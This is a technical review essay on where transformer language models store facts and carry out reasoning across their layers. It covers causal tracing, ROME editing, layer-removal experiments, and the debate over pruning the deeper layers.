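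In tests on thousands of false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in practically every case. It did the same for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts in GPT-2 XL and 99.1 percent in GPT-J. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer in 75.4 percent of cases after the edit, down from 78.1 percent before. Edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the peak of the traces. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the MLPs they had traced store the facts.

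### Does tracing predict where to edit?

That agreement is between two averages. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these, the largest effect was in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

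If edits work best where the model stores a fact, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation between trace strength and editing success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The table shows how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explains.

| Factor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
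| Both | 0.948 |

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. Much of the 0.947 probably reflects the failure of edits at that layer, and there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But this can't fully explain the results, because they were similar when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases or related subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or replaced ROME with other editing methods.

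They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject. Across all combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in results on average, and including the tracing results never raised that share by more than 3.2 percentage points. Erasure is the most informative of these tasks because one would expect it to depend on where the fact is stored.

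One could conclude that causal tracing doesn't find where models store facts. It measures which activations are enough to restore an answer after researchers corrupt the input, and a model may not depend on the same activations when the input is intact. On this view, the results show where information about the subject passes through the model, which doesn't justify saying that facts are stored there.

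Hase and colleagues conclude instead that editing success is the wrong test of where a fact is stored. Tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change most affects the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at layer 6 can override what layers 16 to 20 contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

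This second explanation seems more likely to me, because it accounts for ROME working at almost any layer. It also fits the conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. But if an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, ROME's success at layer 18 no longer confirms that GPT-2 XL stores its facts there, and tracing is the only remaining evidence for that location.

### Attention or MLPs in newer models

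Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 decoders from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model had answered correctly. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, so the results don't cover DeepSeek's own architecture.

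At the last token of the subject, restoring early MLPs helped most in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more than MLPs in these models. The DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama.

A second test contradicts this conclusion. In the layers where the effects had been most concentrated, it restored the subject's vector but kept one part of the model corrupted. If recall depends on that part, most of the benefit of restoring the vector should disappear.

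| Model | Benefit lost without attention | Benefit lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is unavailable. They therefore zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the 50 most probable tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing attention in early layers greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

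This shows that Qwen needs its early attention, but not that the facts are stored there. Removing attention from five layers near the input may disrupt everything that follows, including the MLPs' ability to recognize the subject. An obvious role for early attention is to combine the parts of a name, so that the vector at the end of "Space Needle" represents the tower and not just a needle. But this cannot fully explain the difference between Qwen and the other families, because the difference remained when Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects.

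A model's family doesn't reliably predict whether it relies on attention either. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and removing it caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, although restoration had suggested that this model relied on its MLPs. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary, but none consistently separated the models that relied on attention from the rest.

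### The same site in diffusion models

Tracing by a different group also points to MLPs in Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two decoders, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each token can draw on text on both sides. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights.

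In all four models, the main site was the MLPs in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in Qwen and Dream, but it was secondary to the MLPs. The two groups agree that early attention matters more in Qwen than in Llama, but disagree about whether it matters more than the MLPs in Qwen.

The site was less distinct in the diffusion models. For facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18 to 57 percent of Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent of Qwen's. Recall seems to be more spread out in these models.

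Park and Jo also tested whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit, by moving a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model. The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had declined. This would be expected if an edit can override a fact from many places in the model. The tracing in Dream appears sound, since it agreed almost perfectly (0.98) with two other ways of locating recall: removing MLP outputs, and estimating their influence from gradients. The strong correlation between tracing and editing success in LLaDA therefore may not hold in other models. Both models' correlations with editing success compare averages over facts, so they don't conflict with the near-zero correlations for individual facts in GPT-J.

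Editing success also depended heavily on the length of the new answer. In LLaDA, edits worked in 92 percent of cases when the answer was one token long, but in only 27 percent when it was four tokens long. The original method prepares an edit for a state in which the whole answer is blank, but LLaDA passes through partly filled states as it writes. When Park and Jo included such states in the preparation, success on four-token answers rose to 73 percent, although they edited the same layers as before. The low initial success rate was therefore not a good reason to reject those layers as the location of the facts.

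### How deep is the middle?

Researchers use different words for similar places. Meng and colleagues located the site in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, while Choe and colleagues, who traced the same model, located it in the early layers. Relative depth makes the results easier to compare. The first row of the table shows the peak of a trace, and the other rows show layers that researchers chose to edit.

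| Model | Layers in the model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (trace) | 48 | 0.33 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| LLaDA 8B | 32 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Dream 7B | 28 | 0.18 to 0.29 |

None of these windows reaches the midpoint, and in Llama 3 8B the best window begins at the second layer. Following the rule literally and editing layers 15 to 18 of Llama would be far from the best choice, though the edit might still work. Dream's best window is earlier than Qwen's, even though Dream was initialized from Qwen's weights. Since edits succeed over a broad range of layers, small differences between these windows mean little.

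The wording problem is clearest in a model with only two layers. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on facts about an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, such as "two steps clockwise from entity 8 is entity 4". In causal tracing, the first layer's MLP scored higher than the second's. Nishi and colleagues consider this consistent with the finding that early and middle MLPs matter more in GPT, and they edited the first layer because it was the only early site available.

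With two layers, though, "early" and "middle" can't be told apart, because the first layer is both at the start of the network and at a relative depth of 0.5. The result fits equally well with the rule that facts sit anywhere except in the last layer.

The architecture alone is enough to produce this result. In these prompts the relation comes after the entity, and the model answers at the relation's position. An MLP's output at the entity's position can affect the answer only if a later attention layer moves it to the relation's position. No attention layer follows the second MLP, so only the first MLP's output at the entity's position can influence the answer.

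The same constraint applies to larger decoders. When more text follows the subject, the last layer's MLP at the subject's final token cannot contribute to the answer, and the MLPs just below it have few attention layers above them to carry their output to later tokens. Tracing therefore never finds the site at the top of the network partly because of the order of the computation, rather than anything the model learned about facts. The constraint doesn't explain why the site is a third of the way up rather than two thirds.

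An edit at the traced layer of the toy model can also affect other facts. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly, its accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 percentage points, even for relations unconnected to the edit. The interference is this severe partly because the model is small, representing 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers. But the result fits poorly with the idea that a fact is an entry one can replace on its own.

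The rule holds in a weaker form for the models tested. They usually recall a simple fact about a named subject using MLPs in the first half of the network, acting on tokens at or near the end of the name. The evidence comes mostly from short English prompts with one-word answers, and from dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP weights. These studies did not test the rule on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs and include many of the largest recent models.

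## Does reasoning happen in the late layers?

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the pivotal role in multi-step reasoning to the intermediate layers. The late layers would also be a natural place for reasoning if models recall facts in the first half of the network, since they could combine those facts afterwards. Depending on the experiment, evidence from newer models points to the late layers, the middle layers or a spread across many layers. The results differ partly because the models differ and partly because researchers use "reasoning" for two different processes.

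### Reasoning in one pass and reasoning in writing

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. If the model has to answer immediately, it must find both in a single forward pass (one trip through the layers). If it looks up Lennon's spouse only after identifying Lennon, that lookup has to happen in a later layer.

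The model can also write "John Lennon performed Imagine. His spouse was" before answering. Each token it writes becomes input and passes through all the layers. Once "Lennon" is part of the text, the early layers can process the name as if the user had typed it, so the model can look up the spouse in the same layers it used to identify the singer. A 32-layer model can perform at most 32 layers of computation in sequence before it writes a token, but about 3,200 over 100 tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) compares such written steps to an external working memory.

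Every layer runs once per token, so a later step in written reasoning need not use a later layer. This weakens any simple claim that such reasoning happens in the late layers. Researchers can still ask which layers a model needs most to write correct steps, but the answer doesn't show where in the network the reasoning takes place.

### Removing one layer at a time

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write out solutions to school-level word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and harder problems from MATH500. They set all the attention and MLP weights in a single layer to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, and repeated this for each layer. They tested four versions of each model: the base model and versions trained to follow instructions, to imitate a stronger reasoning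 model (distillation), or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Removing layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 in Llama, reduced accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. These critical layers were late in Qwen but near the midpoint in Llama. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent. Removing one of the first layers was worse still, because the models then stopped producing coherent text.

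The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model and at all five MATH500 difficulty levels. This is good evidence that training a model to reason better doesn't move its critical layers, at least in these two families and at this size.

The contrast between mathematics and trivia is less informative, because a written solution gives the damaged model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that removing a layer spoils one step in ten. A task with one step then loses 10 percent of its accuracy, but a task with ten steps keeps only

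$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

of it, a loss of 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a similar amount of damage per step could produce a contrast as large as the one Nepal and colleagues found. It would not explain why the losses in mathematics are concentrated in a few layers.

Nepal and colleagues suggest that these layers matter because they relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They clustered the token vectors at each layer and compared the clusters with those in the first layer. On mathematics, the clusters differed most around the critical depths, while on trivia they hardly changed. However, they used a single long prompt for each task and describe this analysis as exploratory.

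Their examples of failed solutions suggest a narrower explanation, that removing a layer impaired the models' arithmetic but not their planning. One problem asks how many hours a person who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and tried to divide 120 by 0.4, but wrote 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also chose a sensible method, but divided 20 by 8 and got 4 instead of 2.5.

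### Is the missing ability reasoning or arithmetic?

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) followed this up. Removing deeper layers from Qwen2.5 7B often caused arithmetic errors, while in Llama 3.1 8B, removing middle layers did. One pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. The two research groups overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

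To separate arithmetic from writing, they asked the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. On 200 of these problems, Llama's accuracy dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle, and these drops corresponded to those on GSM8K. The model has to answer in one forward pass, so the damage can't come just from errors accumulating over a long solution. Many failures in written mathematics probably start as failed calculations within single passes.

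Garbled output doesn't explain the failures either. In Qwen and Llama, text quality stayed largely intact when layers were removed around the point where removal hurt most. Removing layer 24 from a third model, Mistral 7B, made it ramble after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop.

The critical layers matter for more than arithmetic. Removing layer 23 from Qwen also sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in the code it wrote. Summaries of news articles changed little unless the removal damaged the model's text in general. Layer 23 may matter whenever Qwen has to keep exact track of something, but these experiments do not show whether the layer does the tracking or only passes the result on. A small drop in performance also does not prove that a removed layer was uninvolved, since other layers may compensate through self-repair.

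Further training recovered only part of the accuracy lost to pruning. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, average accuracy on the one-token arithmetic problems fell from 72.5 to 29 percent. Training the pruned models on answers written by the original models raised it to 51.1 percent.

### How the scoring method moves the critical layers

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that the apparent location of an ability also depends on how researchers score the answers. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. With likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the model had to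 write its answer, removing middle or deeper layers also substantially reduced performance.

The models and questions were the same, so this difference comes from how the models were tested. Likelihood scoring only requires the model to rank a few options correctly, whereas a written answer can go wrong at any token. Song and colleagues attribute the extra losses to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long passages. Some losses could also occur because a model fails to stop or puts its answer in the wrong format.

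Differences in scoring complicate the conclusion that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The main tests of retrieval and commonsense knowledge used likelihood scoring, but GSM8K used written answers, so the task and the scoring method changed together. On MathQA, a mathematics benchmark scored by likelihood, removing a layer from Llama lowered plain accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, with losses in both the early and middle layers.

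The paper's GSM8K results also differ between model families. In the 36-layer Qwen3 8B, removing layer 6 (near the input), layer 23 (about two thirds of the way up) or layer 35 (the last) sharply reduced accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Llama 3.1 8B depended most on its shallow and middle layers, before and after distillation. The paper's abstract says that reasoning "relies heavily on deeper layers", which fits part of the Qwen3 result but not the Llama result.

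Song and colleagues also tested whether distillation had improved particular layers. They replaced one layer's attention output weights in the distilled Llama with those of the original model. This lowered performance by up to 6 percentage points in the early and middle layers and by less in the later ones. In Llama, even the gains from reasoning training therefore seem to depend less on the late layers than on earlier ones.

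### Two facts in a single pass

Two-step factual questions test the order of reasoning within one forward pass more directly. For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built a set of 82,020 questions like the one about Imagine. They excluded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it still said "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song or the word "performer".

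To find the layer where "John Lennon" becomes available, they used Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe one of its own vectors. They copied the vector at the end of "Imagine" from a given layer into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by a placeholder. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the first step as complete at that layer. They looked for Yoko Ono in the same way at the last token of the question. They also applied the logit lens to what each MLP adds at that token, to find the first one that favored the model's answer.

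The table gives the average layer for questions that the models answered correctly, with relative depth in parentheses.

| Model | Layers | First step readable | Final answer readable | An MLP first favors the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 16.2 (0.51) | 25.2 (0.79) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 16.9 (0.42) | 33.1 (0.83) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 13.5 (0.42) | 27.8 (0.87) |
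| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 30.7 (0.38) | 68.0 (0.85) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (0.17) | 14.1 (0.44) | 20.5 (0.64) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (0.14) | 13.5 (0.38) | 22.4 (0.62) |

In all six models, the first step became readable before the final answer, as expected if the models work through the steps in order. But the final answer was readable by about the midpoint, well before any MLP favored it as the next token. Researchers could therefore place the second step in the middle layers if they used Patchscopes, or in the late layers if they used the logit lens.

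Patchscopes may also place both steps too early. A vector copied into a low layer of the second prompt still passes through most of the network, so the model could use those layers to finish a lookup that it had only begun in the original run.

Models often fail on two-step questions even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues argue that this is sometimes because the first step finishes so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge for the second. In Llama 3 8B, first-step answers such as "John Lennon" appeared later when the model failed, at layer 11.9 on average compared with 8.9 when it succeeded. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B they appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, and in Llama 2 7B there was hardly any difference.

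The stronger evidence for their explanation comes from back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into the same position at an earlier layer and lets the model continue from there. This gives the model a second chance to use the layers in between. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token patched. A failure counted as corrected if at least one pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The results therefore show that extra passes through some layers can help, but the percentages overstate what a fixed choice of layers would achieve.

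Two-step reasoning may also fail for reasons other than running out of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that higher layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it correctly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that small transformers failed on new combinations of facts they had learned separately. Training had never required these models to treat "Lennon" as the same thing when it was the answer to one question and when it was the start of another. Adding training examples in which the model repeats such a name restored two-step reasoning without extra layers.

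When a question requires a longer chain of facts, the answers to its steps don't always appear in the expected order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. The reversal remained after they filtered out noisy Patchscopes results.

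Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question can lead a model to represent likely answers before it has worked out the steps. If a question ends by asking for a country's capital, for example, a few famous capitals may become readable almost immediately. An early correct answer may therefore be a lucky guess that the model still has to confirm. Disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens strongly affected the answers of GPT-J, an older and weaker model, but had a much smaller effect on those of Llama 3 8B. This suggests that Llama relied less on such guesses, even though they were readable in its early layers.

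### Logic problems in four models

Chen and colleagues tested reasoning that doesn't require stored facts. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and ends with "C is". The model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately. To find out at which layers each part of the prompt matters, the researchers replaced the attention and MLP outputs for that part with average values, one layer at a time.

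In Qwen3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, replacing the stated facts did the most damage in the early layers, replacing the definition of C did the most in the middle layers, and replacing the final "C is" did the most in the late layers. The order was the same when the definition came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text. However, the facts and the definition mattered in earlier layers in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen3.

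Like the recall of facts, the late stage results partly from the architecture, since the model makes its prediction at the final token. The switch from facts to definition is more informative because the architecture does not determine where it happens.

The late layers also processed words that came before the final ones. In another experiment, patching late-layer activations at the tokens "True" and "False" in the stated facts still changed the answer, and the effect tended to be larger for harder rules (the average correlation was 0.45). On difficult problems, these models seem to use the facts again late in the forward pass.

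The evidence is much better for Qwen3 than for Llama or Mistral. Chen and colleagues analyzed only pairs in which a model correctly answered both the original problem and an altered version. With the facts first, Qwen3 8B got both right in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 38 percent for Llama and 35 percent for Mistral. Random guessing would give 25 percent, so many of the Llama and Mistral pairs may be lucky guesses. Removing attention heads that supposedly have specific roles also gave clear results only in Qwen3. In Mistral, removing other heads at random did considerable damage too.

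### Late, middle or spread out?

The best recent evidence that reasoning happens in the late layers comes from a model that handles both images and text. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems, and found that it depended mostly on the last third of its layers. They also froze parts of the network during reinforcement learning on visual problems. Freezing the middle or late third removed most of the improvement, while freezing the early third had much less effect. But the freezing experiment shows which layers have to change for the model to improve, and a layer can be essential to reasoning without needing further training.

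In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning happens in the middle layers. They trained a probe to recognize patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat" and tested it on sequences of entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probe used only what each layer added to the residual stream, as a test of computation should. It worked best in the middle layers, and they report broadly similar results in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models.

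Zhang and colleagues also skipped layers only while the model read a GSM8K question, then used all layers while it wrote the solution. Skipping middle layers changed the later computation most, so these layers contribute to written reasoning partly before the solution begins. However, the experiment measured how much the later layers' outputs changed, not whether the solutions got worse. This measure also probably underestimates the importance of the last layers, because few layers follow them. And recognizing that two sequences share a pattern is a much simpler task than solving a word problem.

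Another way to look for reasoning layers is to run some layers twice. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) divided a model into six blocks of four layers and trained it to repeat one of them. Repeating either of the two middle blocks worked best, and the earlier one was often strongest on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) instead reports "reasoning circuits" near both ends of nine models, at 10 to 25 and 85 to 100 percent of their depth. Its evidence is weak. Repeating three early layers raised Mistral 7B's score on one reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent, but those scores match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test was probably tiny. On 250 questions, repeating layers lowered Mistral's score from 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

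The claim that reasoning happens in the late layers does not hold in general. Llama 3.1 8B depends most on layers near the middle for arithmetic, and on shallow and middle layers for written word problems in Song and colleagues' tests. Arithmetic in Qwen2.5 7B can fairly be called late, but the critical layers for written mathematics in Qwen3 8B range from near the input to the very end. The middle layers are the best single guess for where models recognize abstract patterns and where the answer to a two-step factual question becomes readable.

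A weaker version of the rule holds within one forward pass. When a model uses an intermediate answer, the result that depends on it usually appears in a later layer than the intermediate answer, though not necessarily near the end of the model. Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These studies did not test the largest current models, which often write thousands of tokens before answering and so depend least on reasoning within a single pass.

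## Can the deeper layers be removed without much loss?

Researchers have removed a quarter or more of a model's layers, a practice called layer pruning, and reported little damage, although removing even a single layer can ruin a model's arithmetic. Two papers from March 2024 make the strongest case for pruning, and both conclude that many of the deeper layers are expendable. Later studies dispute how to identify an expendable layer and which tests reveal the damage.

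### Cutting half of Llama 2 70B

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that removing layers that barely change the residual stream should do little harm. Removing an early layer is riskier, because every later layer then receives unfamiliar input.

To choose $n$ neighboring layers to remove, they compared the vector entering the block with the vector leaving it, at the last token of a text:

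$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged it over many texts and removed the block with the smallest distance. They then "healed" the model with a little more training, so that the layers on either side of the cut would fit together again.

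"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tested layer removal on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As more layers were removed, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose close to 40 of its 80 layers before its accuracy dropped sharply.

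The best blocks to remove were usually deep but did not include the last layer. A simpler rule, removing the deepest layers except the last, did badly without healing, but with healing it did almost as well as removing the best block.

Performance on other measures worsened sooner. Even after healing, the model's loss on next-token prediction rose steadily as more layers were removed. In Llama 2 70B, removing any layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K's word problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short text continues. Accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge, and that having to write many tokens doesn't explain why some tasks are more sensitive to layer removal.

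The second conclusion rests on a poor test. The unpruned model scored about 43 percent on MMLU when it reasoned in writing and about 69 percent when it answered directly. Its written reasoning evidently wasn't helping, so we can learn little from this result about tasks in which the answer depends on every written step.

### ShortGPT and the cosine score

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately. Their measure, Block Influence, compares a token's vector before and after layer $\ell$ and averages over tokens and texts:

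$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+1)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+1)}\|}\right]$$

Each layer's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores close to 0. Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers, those with the lowest scores, without retraining. The table compares scores on MMLU with scores on XSum, which asks for short summaries of news articles.

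| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | XSum before | XSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 | 44.0 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 | 45.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 | 52.1 | 25.0 | 15.1 |

The paper's introduction gives Llama 2 13B's MMLU score after pruning as 52.2. The pruned models could still pick multiple-choice answers but no longer write a usable summary. Men and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that errors accumulate as a model writes.

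The pruned Llama 2 models reportedly kept 86 and 92 percent of their average score over 13 benchmarks. These figures understate the loss because they include tests on which Llama 2 7B was already guessing before pruning, so its scores had little room to fall. On CMNLI, which offers three answers, it scored 33.0 percent both before and after pruning. On WSC, which offers two, it scored 50.0 percent before and 52.5 percent after.

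The last layer was again an exception. Removing it raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.4, and removing only its attention part raised it to 7.7. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is effectively part of the output step.

They also explain why deep layers get low scores. Most modern decoders normalize the vector before each attention and MLP part, so each part adds a vector of roughly constant length to a stream that keeps growing. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After $\ell$ layers the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$, and the next layer scores

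$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}$$

The score is 0.106 after 4 layers and 0.008 after 64. Both layers add the same amount to the stream, yet the deeper one looks about a fourteenth as important. Men and colleagues treat the growth of the stream as a reason to expect deep layers to matter little, but it is at least as good a reason not to use this score to compare layers at different depths.

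### Do deeper models only take smaller steps?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied what the deeper layers contribute, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and mostly with ten GSM8K problems. The layers' contributions, relative to the norm of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers.

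Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on the computations of later layers than skipping one in the first half, and it barely affected the processing of later tokens. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was about to predict. The logit lens showed that predictions started to approach the final one near the midpoint. They infer that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and does not produce results for later computation to build on.

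They also tested whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for anything new. They took two separately trained models, Qwen2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen2.5 14B with 48. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the large model's vector at layer $\ell$ from the small model's vector at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|h_\ell^{14B} - f(h_m^{1.5B})\|}{\|h_\ell^{14B}\|}$$

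The small model's layers best predict the large model's layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds to roughly layer 24 of the large one. This fits the idea that the large model spreads the same computation over more layers. If it did something new in its extra layers, no layer of the small model should predict those layers well. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model takes smaller steps toward the same result.

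The maps are good evidence that vectors in the two models change in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the large model computes nothing new. A linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small part that determines the answer. And since both models start from the input words and end at a prediction of the next token, layers at similar relative depths should resemble each other somewhat even if the two models compute that prediction differently.

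Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder mathematics problems or longer chains of facts made models rely more on later layers. Using the same methods, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 models underused their depth across model sizes, training strategies and tasks, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports partly conflicting results from five families of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some larger models reached a plausible prediction in fewer layers when the task was easier, and models used more layers to combine information across tokens when a chain of relations was longer. Some layers that can be removed without much loss on easy inputs may therefore be needed for hard ones.

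A model's layers also don't become removable just because it uses depth inefficiently. If a model spreads one computation in small steps over 48 layers, it may be able to do without any one of them, but removing twelve leaves a quarter of the computation undone.

### A small change with large consequences

Cosine similarity became a popular way to choose which layers to prune partly because it gives consistent results. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it always picked the same layers, whichever sample of pre-training data the researchers used. This consistency doesn't show that those were the right layers to prune.

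*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a low cosine score doesn't guarantee that a layer can be removed safely. This score is the same as Block Influence. For any set of distinct texts, each with a correct answer, and any positive number $\epsilon$, however small, there is a decoder that answers every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly $\epsilon$, but that gets every answer wrong once that layer is removed.

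The proof uses what Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect, where one layer makes a tiny change and later layers amplify it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the first has no effect on the answer. A layer changes (100, 1) to (100, −1). The cosine similarity is 9,999/10,001, so the layer scores only 0.0002. A later layer then multiplies the second number by 1,000, and the model answers "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if it is negative. The low-scoring layer has therefore changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Other layers can get high scores by making big changes to the first number.

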